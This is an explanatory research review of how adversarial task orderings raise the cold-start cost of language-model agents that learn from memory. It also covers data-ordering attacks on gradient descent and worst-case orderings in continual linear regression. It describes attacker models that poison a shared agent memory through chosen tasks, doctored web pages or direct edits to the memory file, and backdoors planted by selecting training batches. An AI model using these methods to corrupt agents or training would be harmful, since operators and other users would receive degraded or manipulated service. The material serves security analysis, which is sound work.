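# Adversarial task orderings and the cold-start cost of agents that learn online

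## How agents learn from a stream of tasks, and what they take on trust

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks on a website or a computer. It reads the current state, picks an action such as a click or a shell command, reads the result, and repeats until it stops or runs out of steps. Most agents start every task from the same point, however many similar tasks they have already done. In the last few years, researchers have built agents that improve during use, mostly without changing the model's weights. After each task, the agent saves notes from the attempt, and some of those notes are included in the prompt for later tasks.

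A *task stream* is the sequence of tasks the agent receives one at a time, without seeing later ones in advance. A *trajectory* is the record of one attempt: the request, the agent's actions, what it observed and the result. The *memory bank* is the store of notes, workflows, skills or past trajectories the agent consults on later tasks. The *no-memory baseline* is the same agent doing the same tasks without carrying anything from one to the next.

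How a learning agent handles its fiftieth task depends partly on the forty-nine before it. The same tasks in another order could leave it with different notes, or with hardly any. The designers of these systems have mostly not asked whether an attacker who controls the order could make the agent fail more often, or cost more to run, before its memory becomes useful.

### The learning loop

Write Mₜ for the memory bank after t tasks, with M₀ empty. One round of the loop goes as follows.

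1. Task qₜ arrives.
2. The system looks up notes in Mₜ₋₁ and puts them in the agent's prompt.
3. The agent attempts the task, which produces a trajectory τₜ.
4. A judge, usually the same language model with a different prompt, reads the request and the trajectory and marks the attempt a success or a failure.
5. An update rule U turns the trajectory and its verdict into new notes: Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ).

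Papers use different notation for the same recursion. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) writes it as an "evolve" function of the previous state and the latest trajectory. *SkillAny* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a skill library that starts empty and adds whatever the latest task yields.

Two designs are the standard examples. The older, *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), has the agent save routines called workflows. Each workflow has a short description of a goal and a series of steps, and each step records the state of the page, the reasoning and the action. The extraction prompt specifies sub-tasks rather than whole tasks, with blanks in place of particulars, so a request to buy dry cat food on Amazon yields a routine for searching for any product. The agent saves workflows only from attempts that the judge marks as successes. On WebArena,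 a benchmark of 812 tasks on realistic websites such as a shop, a forum, a code host and a map, the method solved 35.5% of tasks with GPT-4, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that worked without human-written routines.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons instead of routines, and draws them from failures as well as successes. The model explains why a successful attempt worked, or what went wrong in a failed one and how to prevent it. Each trajectory yields at most three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The system adds these to the bank and never prunes or merges them. For each new request, it uses embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, to find the most similar past request and retrieve the items from it. On shopping tasks, success rose from 39.0% with no memory to 49.7% with one past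 experience retrieved, but was only 44.4% with four. Over 684 WebArena tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReasoningBank raised success from 40.5% to 48.8%, compared with 44.1% for Agent Workflow Memory.

Those models are old now, so Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce re-ran both methods from a stronger baseline in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), using a GPT-5-mini agent that solved 54.8% of WebArena without memory. In the usual task order, ReasoningBank added 1.5 points, which they could not distinguish from noise, and Agent Workflow Memory added nothing.

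### Why the order matters

Wang and colleagues give a good example, though they present it as a strength. On the map site, the agent first learned to find a place by its name. When a later task asked for a place's zip code, the agent followed the stored workflow for the first steps, worked out the rest, and saved a longer workflow for getting zip codes. If the zip-code task came first, the agent would have to find the whole route with clicks and typing alone. It might succeed, but if it failed, it would save nothing and start the next task with no more workflows than before. The success rate on the map tasks rose over roughly the first 40 and then levelled off, so a run of early failures would come when the agent does most of its learning.

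Task order affects what an agent learns in two ways. The agent has little in memory during early tasks whatever the order, so it matters which tasks come first. Memory also changes the trajectories that feed later memory. ReasoningBank shows this second effect clearly because its update only appends, so the same trajectories would give the same final store in any order. But an agent attempting task B reads whatever task A left in memory, so its attempt, and the lessons it learns, may differ depending on whether B comes before or after A. Agent Workflow Memory also depends on order in another way. According to Ye and colleagues, its implementation checks each new workflow for duplication against the existing ones, so the version that came first can be the one that stays.

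Yan and colleagues suggest a mechanism, the "bootstrap loop", that an adversary could exploit by choosing the task order. A model extracts good notes from the tasks it solves, and these help it solve more, but a model that fails most of its early tasks has little to extract. They proposed this loop to explain why the weakest of their three models did worse, on average, with memory than without. They did not test it by sorting tasks by difficulty, so it remains only a plausible explanation.

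The agent also gets no second try. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster, Stronger*, make this an explicit rule for SpeedRunner, their system for learning skills as program code. Once a task is over, nobody can undo it or run it again, as in customer service or trading. To apply the rule to a rival method, Agent Skill Induction, they had to remove its check that tries out each new skill on the task that produced it. Li and colleagues keep such a check. They rerun the attempt with the new skill in place of the original clicks, and store the skill only if the judge still rates the attempt a success. This is possible on a benchmark site but not with a real flight booking.

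### Stated and unstated assumptions

The designers explicitly assume that tasks arrive one at a time, the agent cannot see ahead, the memory starts empty, and nobody supplies the right answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that misjudged trajectories lead to incorrect workflows, which lower performance. Ouyang and colleagues found that their judge was right 72.7% of the time on shopping tasks. They also simulated judges of different quality and got similar success rates for accuracies between 70% and 90%. This suggests that the agent can tolerate ordinary noise, since the simulation flipped verdicts at random, but someone who picks the tasks can look for ones that the judge reliably gets wrong.

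How much a wrong verdict hurts depends on what the system stores. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024) introduced *StreamBench*, an early benchmark for agents that learn from a stream, and found that showing a model its own wrong answers lowered accuracy, sometimes below that of a model with no examples at all. Labelling the answers as wrong did not help the model learn from them. Ouyang and colleagues found the opposite with written lessons, where adding failures raised success on shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%. The results may differ because of the form of the notes or because Ouyang and colleagues used newer models.

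The order and origin of the tasks get much less attention.

| Work | Order of tasks | Source of the verdict | When memory changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | benchmark's default order, site by site | language model | after every task |
| Ouyang and colleagues | benchmark's default order | language model | after every task |
| Li and colleagues | WebArena's own numbering, site by site | language model, plus a rerun | after every task |
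| Wu and colleagues | one fixed shuffle, with five as a check | simulated right-or-wrong signal | after every task |
| Yan and colleagues | three shuffles | the agent's own feedback | after every task |
| Huang and colleagues | random samples from a set of tasks | reward and responses from the environment | after every ten tasks |
| Ye and colleagues | default order and two shuffles | true score | after every task |

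None of these orders is hostile. Huang and colleagues come closest to stating this assumption, since their algorithm draws tasks at random from a distribution. Ye and colleagues come closer than the others to questioning it, pointing out that real users may submit tasks in any order, but they tested random orders, which are much milder than the worst order. Ouyang and colleagues list three limitations (a focus on what to store, simple retrieval and storage, and reliance on the judge), and Li and colleagues list two (few websites, and no fine-tuning or personalisation). Neither list includes who sends the tasks or in what order. These papers aimed to show that learning works at all, and their results hold for streams that nobody arranged to do damage.

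The memory bank doesn't record who sent a task either. A ReasoningBank entry holds the request, the trajectory and the memory items, and a workflow holds a description and steps. If an operator later finds that one account behaved badly, the operator cannot pick out the lessons that came from it. Yet there are good reasons to pool memory widely. When Wu and colleagues let three different models share one memory, accuracy on medical diagnosis rose from an average of 70.6% to 83.5%. But an operator who pools memory across customers, rather than only across models as they did, lets one customer's tasks shape the service that another receives.

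Updating after every task makes an agent more vulnerable to adversarial orderings, because it can apply a bad lesson to the next request. If the agent instead updates only after each batch of ten tasks, rearranging tasks within a batch cannot change the skills available for that batch.

### Cold-start cost and the break-even point

The *cold start* is the period in which the memory bank holds too little relevant experience to help. To put a number on it, let c(q, M) be the expected cost of doing task q with memory M, in failures, tokens or minutes. Let W be a warmed memory: the bank that the same agent has after working through a separate set of similar tasks. W stays frozen during the measurement. For an order σ that puts task qₜ in place t, the *cold-start cost* over the first T tasks is

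C(σ, T) = Σ [c(qₜ, Mₜ₋₁) − c(qₜ, W)], for t = 1 to T.

The harm that the order does is this sum minus its average over random orders:

H(σ, T) = C(σ, T) − average of C(π, T) over random orders π.

A random order therefore does zero harm on average, and an unusually favorable order does negative harm. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks in WebArena, ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points became a loss of 4.5. By this measure, the default order had favored the method, and the shuffled order was not adversarial.

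A raw count of early failures can be badly misleading because it depends on the order of the tasks as well as on learning. Ye and colleagues plotted the success rate of their no-memory agent, which learns nothing, along the default order. In two of three plots, it began around 75% and fell below 40% after about task 150. If the same tasks were run in reverse, the curve would rise as if the agent were learning well. Putting hard tasks first therefore increases early failures even when the agent doesn't learn.

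Subtracting the warmed cost removes only part of this, because hard tasks often have more to gain from memory. In an invented stream of two easy and two hard tasks, an agent without memory fails easy tasks 20% of the time and hard ones 80%. With a warmed memory, it fails them 10% and 50% of the time. If the agent's memory stays empty throughout, its cold-start cost over the first two tasks is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 failures when the hard tasks come first, compared with an average of 0.4 over random orders. The formula therefore attributes 0.2 failures of harm to the ordering, even though the agent learns nothing in any order.

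Running the no-memory baseline on the same order sorts this out. Let G(σ, T) be what the agent's actual memory saved, Σ [c(qₜ, ∅) − c(qₜ, Mₜ₋₁)], where ∅ is an empty memory. Then

C(σ, T) = Σ [c(qₜ, ∅) − c(qₜ, W)] − G(σ, T).

The sum on the right is what a warmed memory would have saved on those tasks. An order can raise the cold-start cost by moving the tasks that memory would have helped most earlier, or by shrinking G, but only a smaller G reflects damage to learning. Over the whole stream, the sum is the same for every order because every order contains the same tasks, provided the tester resets the websites in between. The harm is then exactly the lost saving. Yan and colleagues report a measure similar to G, which they call "evolution gain" and define as performance with memory minus the same model's performance with an empty memory.

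Early failures can matter even when the totals are equal. Ye and colleagues remark that an initial failure can make users lose trust in a business system.

In the same test, three identical ReasoningBank runs in the same order differed by 7.8 points between best and worst on the 180 code-host tasks, and runs of the no-memory agent differed by 4.4, so a single run per order would be weak evidence of an order effect. Still, a GPT-5-mini pass through all 812 tasks cost about 25 dollars, so ten orders with three runs each would cost about 750 dollars, plus the overhead of the memory.

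The *break-even point* is the first task from which the learning agent's running total of cost, including the cost of judging attempts and writing notes, stays at or below that of the no-memory baseline on the same order. Whether the agent ever reaches it depends on the unit of cost. Ouyang and colleagues report that their no-memory agent used 50,847 tokens per task. With ReasoningBank, the agent used 1,541 fewer tokens on acting but another 3,748 on judging and extraction, so on average it used 4.3% more tokens per task and did not break even in tokens. But it also solved 48.8% of tasks, compared with 40.5% without memory, so it used fewer tokens per solved task, about 109,000 compared with 126,000.

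Few designers publish enough data to locate the break-even point. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) lists Agent Workflow Memory among several systems that do not report the cost of a task once the routine for it exists. Huang and colleagues tracked output tokens per task and found that SpeedRunner's fell with experience, while those of Agent Skill Induction, which only ever adds skills, rose. For an agent that only adds skills, more experience can delay the break-even point.

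### Three attackers

An *order-only attacker* can rearrange or delay authentic items but cannot add, remove or alter any. This could realistically happen in a shared queue, such as the customer tickets handled by a company's support agent. A dispatcher, or an intruder in the scheduling software, could decide which tickets the agent sees first, even though every ticket is genuine and gets an answer. The attacker can't delay tickets indefinitely, because one that waits for weeks attracts notice. To choose an effective order, the attacker also needs to know which tasks are hard and which lessons help with which tasks. Even ten tasks have 3,628,800 possible orders, too many to try, but the attacker could roughly estimate difficulty by running a copy of the agent without memory on similar tickets.

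A *task-choosing attacker* can submit or select tasks or experiences but cannot write to the memory bank directly. For example, a public travel assistant might keep one memory for all its users. The attacker opens an account and sends requests, and the agent writes to that memory itself, using its own judge. If the service also learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which Wu and colleagues give as the everyday form of their feedback signal, the attacker can supply the verdict too.

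A *content-altering attacker* changes what the agent reads or what it has stored. This could be anyone who can post a product review on a page the agent visits, or anyone with write access to the agent's memory, which in ReasoningBank is a JSON file.

These powers only partly overlap. Someone who can only submit tasks can delay other people's tasks but cannot change their relative order, while a dispatcher who can rearrange every task cannot invent a misleading one. A successful attack through a doctored web page is therefore not evidence that reordering alone would work. Order-only attacks may be weaker, but they would be hard to detect because each task in the queue would pass any inspection of its content.

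## Reordering training data: an attack on gradient descent and worst cases in linear regression

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that someone who controls only the order of the training data can stop an image classifier from learning. Mathematicians have proved how bad an order can be for linear regression, a much simpler learner. Unlike the agents in the previous section, both learners change their weights as they learn, so only some of these results apply to agents.

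Gradient descent trains a model by calculating how its error on some data would change with each weight, then moving the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Stochastic gradient descent does this for one small batch of examples at a time, normally in random order. A full pass through the data is called an epoch.

### Why the order of two batches matters

Gradient descent with step size η starts at weights θ and takes one step on each of two batches, A and B. The batches have gradients g_A and g_B at θ, and their matrices of second derivatives, H_A and H_B, describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. If A comes first, the weights move to θ − ηg_A, where the gradient of B is approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. The first line below shows the result of both steps, and the second shows the result with the batches swapped.

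A then B: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

B then A: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

The two results differ by η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B). Over an epoch of N batches, the same expansion gives the term η² Σ H_j g_k, summed over every pair in which batch k comes before batch j. Instead of leaving the order random, an attacker can choose it to try to push this sum in a harmful direction.

The effect appears even in a model with a single weight, θ. Let the error be (θ − 1)²/2 on batch A and (θ + 1)²/2 on batch B, so the batches pull θ in opposite directions. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, training on A then B ends at −0.01, while B then A ends at +0.01, because the later batch has slightly more influence. With a step size of 0.5, the end points are −0.25 and +0.25, so a step five times as large makes the gap 25 times as large.

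Shumailov and colleagues proved a condition, again for one weight, under which sorting gradients from largest to smallest is certain to raise the expected value of this term. If the gradients follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the second derivative stays between m and M, the condition is σ/μ ≥ √π(M/m − 1). The gradients therefore have to vary a lot relative to their mean. Averaging over a batch of 32 independent examples cuts σ by a factor of about 5.7 and leaves μ unchanged. An attacker who can only reorder whole batches has much less variation to exploit than one who chooses which examples go in each batch.

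### The attack and its results

The attacker intercepts the training data in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the code that draws random samples. In the black-box version, the attacker cannot see the model and knows nothing about the data beforehand, so they train a smaller *surrogate* model on the same batches and use its errors to guess which examples produce large errors in the real model. The formula explains why order can matter, but the attack doesn't optimise it, because calculating the second-order term directly would take a lot of computation. The attacker instead sorts by error, from low to high, from high to low, or in one of two alternating patterns. In the conference version, Shumailov and colleagues concede that large errors do not necessarily come with large gradients in every model.

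The attacker has three ways to interfere. *Reordering* keeps each batch whole and changes the sequence of batches. *Reshuffling* moves individual examples between batches, though each example still appears once per epoch. *Replacement* can repeat some examples and omit others. An attacker who controls only the order of the data can use the first two, which keep the data set intact, but not replacement.

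The targets were a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), a larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), and a small text classifier on AGNews (news stories in four topics). Each surrogate was a weaker model than its target. The table shows the range of test accuracy, in percent, over the four sorting patterns with batches of 32. With recorded data, the attacker stores everything from the first epoch and replays it in a new order in later epochs. With fresh data, the system draws new batches and applies new random crops and rotations to the images every epoch, before the attacker sorts them.

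| Data set | No attack | Reordered, recorded | Reordered, fresh | Reshuffled, recorded | Reshuffled, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 78.2–79.7 | 89.4–90.3 | 26.1–31.0 | 10.6–35.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 51.5–54.0 | 72.4–74.9 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.6–62.4 |
| AGNews | 90.9 | 90.4–91.8 | 90.1–91.0 | 56.5–89.2 | 49.7–88.5 |

Reshuffling did enormous damage, and on CIFAR-10 it did so with fresh data too. The recorded figures for images may even flatter the attacked models. Each figure comes from the model's best epoch, which Shumailov and colleagues say was the first, when the attacker was still only recording. In almost all later epochs the image models were close to guessing. (The training accuracies they list for CIFAR-100, 96% and above, are hard to square with a first epoch, so I would not lean on the exact numbers in that row.)

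The evidence for reordering whole batches is weaker. It lowered accuracy on images by 11 to 24 points with recorded data, but by only 0.2 to 3.2 points with fresh data, and it had no clear effect on text. Recording also removes the new crops and rotations that normally keep an image model from memorising its training set. The attacked models reached over 99% accuracy on the training data and did badly on the test data, which is consistent with memorisation. Replaying the recorded batches in random order would separate the effect of the batch order from the effect of losing the new crops and rotations, but the published tables don't include such a run.

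One test comes close to measuring a prolonged cold start. The attacker reordered the data only in the tenth of 100 epochs and left the others in random order. Sorting whole batches from low to high error in that epoch left accuracy about 3 points lower at the end of training. That drop is small given that each result comes from one run and the standard deviation between runs on images is 1 to 3 points. The worst order, in which each batch held images of only one class, wiped out the model's progress, and the model had not fully recovered 90 epochs later.

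The black-box attacker did about as well as one who could see the model's errors directly, at least for reshuffling on CIFAR-10. Its surrogate was LeNet-5, a much weaker network than the ResNet-18 under attack, so a rough ranking of examples by difficulty was enough.

Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors, which make a model give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears in the picture. They calculated the weight update that doctored pictures would cause, then searched 300 random batches of ordinary pictures for the one with the closest update. With a flag-like trigger, the model gave the attacker's answer up to 91% of the time when the attacker could see the model, and up to 68% with a surrogate model. Training on the doctored pictures themselves achieved over 99%, and normal training about 10%. A trigger made of white lines reached only 34% when the attacker could see the model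 and 18% with a surrogate. The search uses some batches and skips others, so the attack replaces data, although they describe it as reordering.

The weakness does not depend on neural networks. A further test fitted a straight line with two weights, one example at a time. With examples sorted by error, the weights swung around the solution and never settled, and a larger step size made the swings wider. With batches of four, the swings shrank and the weights reached the solution.

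### Later evidence and the lack of a tested defence

Two later studies support the claim that order matters in neural networks, though neither repeats the attack. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues (2023) asked why fairness scores vary so much between training runs of the same model. They found that the main cause was the order of the data, and that changing the order in a single epoch let them control the accuracy for particular groups with a negligible effect on overall performance. An attacker could therefore harm one group of users while overall performance stayed normal.

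Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, reordered whole tasks, which is closer to an agent's situation. They trained a network on three image-classification tasks in turn and swapped the last two. Over 21 sets of tasks, the worse order raised average forgetting (the drop from the best accuracy reached on each earlier task) by 0.11 and lowered average accuracy by 0.06. They also built longer sequences in which neighbouring tasks were either as similar or as dissimilar as possible. Across four data sets, the sequences with similar neighbours caused 0.035 to 0.105 more forgetting than those with dissimilar neighbours. But with only 10 to 20 sets of tasks per comparison, they mostly could not distinguish either kind of sequence from a random one. They ordered tasks by similarity between neighbours, which is only a rule of thumb, so a deliberate search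 for the worst order might have found a worse one.

Shumailov and colleagues tested no defence. They recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in their batches comes from, much as cryptographers do for their keys. Fresh batches removed most of the effect of reordering in their experiments, but did little against reshuffling on CIFAR-10 and would not help if the intruder controlled the sampler.

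### Linear regression: the same tasks, different errors

In *continual linear regression*, each task is a set of linear equations in the weights w. The learner trains on the current task until it solves it exactly, then moves on and never looks back. The theory assumes that some set of weights, w\*, solves all the tasks at once. Gradient descent on a task then ends at the nearest point that solves it, which is a projection:

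wₜ − w\* = Pₜ(wₜ₋₁ − w\*),

where Pₜ is the projection for the task in place t. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) shows that learning a whole task in this way is equivalent to one large gradient step on a modified error, so the results for gradient descent apply here too.

An order effect can appear with only two tasks and two weights. Task A is the equation w₁ = 1, and task B is w₁ + w₂ = 3. The weights start at (0, 0), and the solution to both tasks is (1, 2).

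- **A then B:** (0, 0) → (1, 0) → (2, 1). The final squared error is 1 on A and 0 on B.
- **B then A:** (0, 0) → (1.5, 1.5) → (1, 1.5). The final squared error is 0 on A and 0.25 on B.

The worse order leaves four times the error. Repeating A and B in that order moves the weights to (1, 1) and then (1.5, 1.5), which reduces the error on A from 1 to 0.25.

With more tasks, the gap can become about as wide as possible. In one example, the joint solution is at the origin and the weights start at (1, 0). The learner gets 100 tasks, each solved by any point on a line through the origin, with the lines at 0.9°, 1.8° and so on up to 90° from the starting direction. In that order, solving each task projects the weights onto its line, which turns them by 0.9° and barely shortens them. At the end, the weights are still 0.988 from the joint solution, and the average squared error (with each equation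 scaled to unit length) has only fallen from 0.505 to 0.483. In a random order, consecutive lines usually meet at wide angles, so the error would almost certainly end up close to zero.

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) proves that when tasks arrive in an arbitrary order, forgetting can be catastrophic, meaning that it does not fade however many tasks the learner sees. If the same T tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, forgetting does fade, and after k steps it is at most on the order of T²/√k.

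The guarantees for random orders have improved quickly. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* bounded the expected error after k tasks by a constant times 1/k^¼. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia, Schliserman and colleagues, 2025) improved this to 1/√k, whether the learner draws tasks independently or goes through a shuffled list once. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (October 2026), Schliserman and Koren gave a simpler proof of a bound of order 1/k, which they credit Dereziński and Dong with reaching first. No proof can improve on that rate, because the error shrinks no faster for some collections of tasks. Schliserman and Koren's proof covers independent draws, in which a task can come up twice.

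All these bounds apply to the average over random task orders. They hold for any collection of tasks, however difficult, that has a joint solution. They give no guarantee for a particular order, whether it is unlucky or deliberately chosen.

### How a greedy order can fail

Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, studied a learner that picks its own order. By Pythagoras, each projection reduces the squared distance to the joint solution by the square of the step:

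‖wₜ − w\*‖² = ‖wₜ₋₁ − w\*‖² − ‖wₜ − wₜ₋₁‖².

It therefore seems sensible to choose the task that causes the largest step, which is called the maximum-distance rule. An alternative that needs less computation, the maximum-residual rule, chooses the task with the largest current error. In the example with A and B, both rules start with B, which gives the better order.

In experiments on 50 random regression tasks with 100 weights, both greedy rules reduced the average error faster than a random order. They also beat it on 50 two-class problems made from CIFAR-100, where a simple classifier learned on top of a fixed image network. The maximum-residual rule worked just as well there when it estimated each task's error from 1% of the data. For tasks that leave only one direction of the weights free, Tsipory and colleagues proved that the maximum-distance rule brings the error to at most 1/(eT)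 after T tasks, where e is about 2.718.

For general tasks, though, someone who knows the rule can design a collection that defeats it. Tsipory and colleagues built one for every number of weights d from 30 upwards, with d − 1 tasks. Each task requires all the weights after some position to be zero. The greedy rule takes the tasks in an order that moves this position along by one each time, so each new task allows one more weight to be nonzero. The projection makes that weight nonzero, so the weights no longer solve any earlier task. The final error is at least 1/8 − 1/(4d), on a scale where the maximum is 1, so it does not shrink as the number of tasks grows. In their run with 999 tasks, the average error rose slowly as the learner worked through them.

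A second construction needs only three weights. Half the tasks have a line of solutions and the other half have a plane. The greedy rule picks the tasks with lines first, because they cause larger steps, and the error falls. Then only the tasks with planes are left, and training on them moves the weights away from the lines. The final error is only about 0.00003, but it stays above 0.0000278 whether the collection has 39 tasks or nearly 40 million.

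In these proofs, the adversary attacks a scheduler by choosing the tasks, and the learner's own rule then produces the bad order. The constructions also matter for attackers who control only the order, because the same tasks in a random order fall under the bound of Attia and colleagues, which Tsipory and colleagues give as 13/√k. An attacker who found such tasks in a queue could do the same damage by imposing the greedy order. However, the proven gap requires a long queue, since 13/√k drops below 1/8 only after about 10,800 tasks. For fewer than 169 tasks, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

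One remedy is to let tasks repeat. The error under the maximum-distance rule then falls at least as fast as a constant times 1/k^⅓. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, however, repetition cancelled the advantage of greedy orders.

The other remedy is a hybrid rule, in which the learner picks greedily while the largest available step stays above a threshold, then puts the remaining tasks in random order. Tsipory and colleagues proved that, with a suitable threshold, any bound of the form C/T^α for a shuffled list also holds for the hybrid rule. This works because every greedy step above the threshold is certain to bring the weights closer to the joint solution, and once no such step remains, the order no longer depends on the tasks. With 10,000 tasks and the bound 13/√T, their formula sets the threshold at about 0.07% of the initial squared distance to the joint solution. The squared steps cannot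 add up to more than that total, so the learner can take at most 1,390 greedy steps before it shuffles the rest. On the harmful collection of 999 tasks, the first greedy step already falls below the threshold, so the hybrid rule would shuffle everything from the start.

In experiments, the hybrid rule did better than a random order but worse than a purely greedy one. The exact threshold also depends on the distance to a solution the learner doesn't yet know, so in practice someone has to guess the threshold.

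### What applies to an agent with frozen weights

An agent that writes notes has no gradient and no projection, so these formulas can't predict how much a bad task order would hurt its performance. The principle behind them, that order matters when one item changes how the learner handles the next, still applies. In gradient descent, that change is a shift in the weights, and its effect on a pair of batches shrinks with the square of the step size. A note in an agent's prompt has no such limit on its effect, since one note can decide whether the next task succeeds.

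Forgetting carries over less well to text memory. New weights overwrite old ones, but a memory bank that only adds notes keeps everything, so an old lesson can fail only because the agent doesn't retrieve it or retrieves something worse. Systems that rewrite their notes are closer to the regression learner. The assumption that one solution fits every task also has no clear counterpart, since a memory bank can hold contradictory lessons. I know of no guarantee like 1/√k for text memory, so shuffling an agent's tasks would be a sensible but unproven precaution.

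Shumailov and colleagues' attacker also had more opportunity than a dispatcher would. It watched a whole epoch before acting, then had dozens more in which to attack. An agent sees each task once, so a dispatcher can sort only the tickets already waiting. But the dispatcher may not need to know much. LeNet-5 was good enough to rank examples for a much stronger network, and 1% of the data was enough to rank tasks. A cheap model might rank support tickets well enough to attack an expensive agent, though these experiments did not involve agents.

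Whether an order is harmful also depends on when errors are counted. The theory above measures the error on all tasks at the end, while cold-start cost counts failures as the tasks arrive. Tsipory and colleagues point out that placing similar tasks next to each other can improve performance during learning, even where placing dissimilar tasks next to each other gives a better final result. In the example with A and B, if both equations are scaled to unit length, the squared errors on arrival are 1 and 2 for A then B, and 4.5 and 0.25 for B then A. B then A ends with less error, but its total error on arrival is higher, at 4.75 compared with 3. The 100 slowly turning lines are an extreme case, where the learner's error on each new task is only about 0.0002 when the task arrives, yet the learner ends up almost as far from the joint solution as it began.

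For single equations of unit length, the error on arrival equals the squared step, so by Pythagoras the total error over the whole stream cannot exceed the initial squared distance, which is 5 in the example, regardless of the order. An agent has no such bound on its total error, because it may learn nothing from a failed attempt and can fail repeatedly due to the same gap in its knowledge.

The failure of greedy orders matters more directly to anyone who lets an agent choose its next task. A support desk that always gave its agent the ticket the agent was most likely to get wrong would follow something like the maximum-residual rule. A customer who understood the rule could influence the order of everyone's tickets by submitting tickets, without access to the queue.

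## Web agents and other agents tested in shuffled task orders

Ye and colleagues ran agents that learn by writing notes on the same tasks in different orders. They tested Agent Workflow Memory, which saves routines, and ReasoningBank, which saves written lessons. When WebArena tasks came in random order, the agent did worse with either method than with no memory. Other groups shuffled tasks and saw little change. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the other groups mostly compared random orders with one another, while Ye and colleagues compared random orders with an unusually favorable one.

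### Two memory methods in three orders

In the re-test, GPT-5-mini did the tasks and wrote the notes. Besides WebArena, the tests covered the 910 tasks in VisualWebArena, where the agent must interpret images on shopping, forum and classified-ad sites, and 267 tasks from SCUBA, a benchmark for customer relationship management software. Ye and colleagues ran each method three times per order, starting each run with an empty memory. After every task, they gave the note-writing model the benchmark's true score because they had found a language model's scores too noisy. Both methods therefore had better feedback than they would get in real use.

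The default order follows the task numbers, and lower-numbered tasks tend to be easier. This is why the no-memory agent's success rate started around 75% and then fell on two of the three sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted. On the third, it also started high but then fluctuated. They suspect that the benchmark writers began with simple tasks and worked up to harder ones. An agent that starts at 75% fails about 8 of its first 30 tasks. In a shuffled order, at WebArena's average success rate of about 55%, it would fail about 14, so it would write its first notes from attempts that failed much more often.

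The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. They did not shuffle SCUBA.

| Benchmark and method | No memory | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
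| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |
| SCUBA, Agent Workflow Memory | 29.7 | 28.0 | – | – |
| SCUBA, ReasoningBank | 29.7 | 31.1 | – | – |

After three more runs of each agent in the default order, ReasoningBank's gain on WebArena was still 1.4 points, and its p-value had fallen from 0.23 to 0.07, which is above the usual threshold for significance. The loss in the shuffled orders is much clearer. In the first shuffle, the agent with ReasoningBank failed about 40 more tasks than the agent without memory. If the sites vary independently, their published spreads imply that ReasoningBank's overall score varies by roughly one point between runs. On that estimate, the 6.5-point drop from the default order to the first shuffle is about seven times its standard error.

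The first shuffle also lowered ReasoningBank's success rate with two other models. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate fell from 40.5% in the default order to 37.0%, compared with 40.6% without memory. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from 51.0% to 48.0%, compared with 49.0% without memory, so the shuffle mainly removed the gain from memory.

On VisualWebArena, only Agent Workflow Memory scored lower with shuffled tasks, by about two points. ReasoningBank scored slightly higher in both shuffles than in the default order. Shuffling therefore does not always lower scores, even for the same method and model.

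### Where the loss fell

Nearly all of ReasoningBank's loss on WebArena came from three of the benchmark's six task groups. Each shuffled figure below is the average of the two shuffles.

| Group (tasks) | No memory | ReasoningBank, default | ReasoningBank, shuffled | Workflow Memory, default | Workflow Memory, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop (187) | 45.8 | 52.8 | 43.4 | 48.3 | 43.4 |
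| Shop administration (182) | 62.6 | 60.6 | 56.4 | 59.7 | 55.0 |
| Code host (180) | 53.9 | 59.3 | 46.0 | 51.7 | 45.7 |
| Map (109) | 53.2 | 48.6 | 49.3 | 50.5 | 46.3 |
| Forum (106) | 69.5 | 71.1 | 70.4 | 72.3 | 70.3 |
| Several sites (48) | 34.0 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 32.6 | 27.4 |

With ReasoningBank, success fell by 13 points on the code host, 9 on the shop, 4 on the shop's administration pages, and less than a point elsewhere. The other two models also lost 7 to 8 points on the code host in the first shuffle. The code host, shop and administration pages have the most tasks, so a bad early note can affect more later tasks there.

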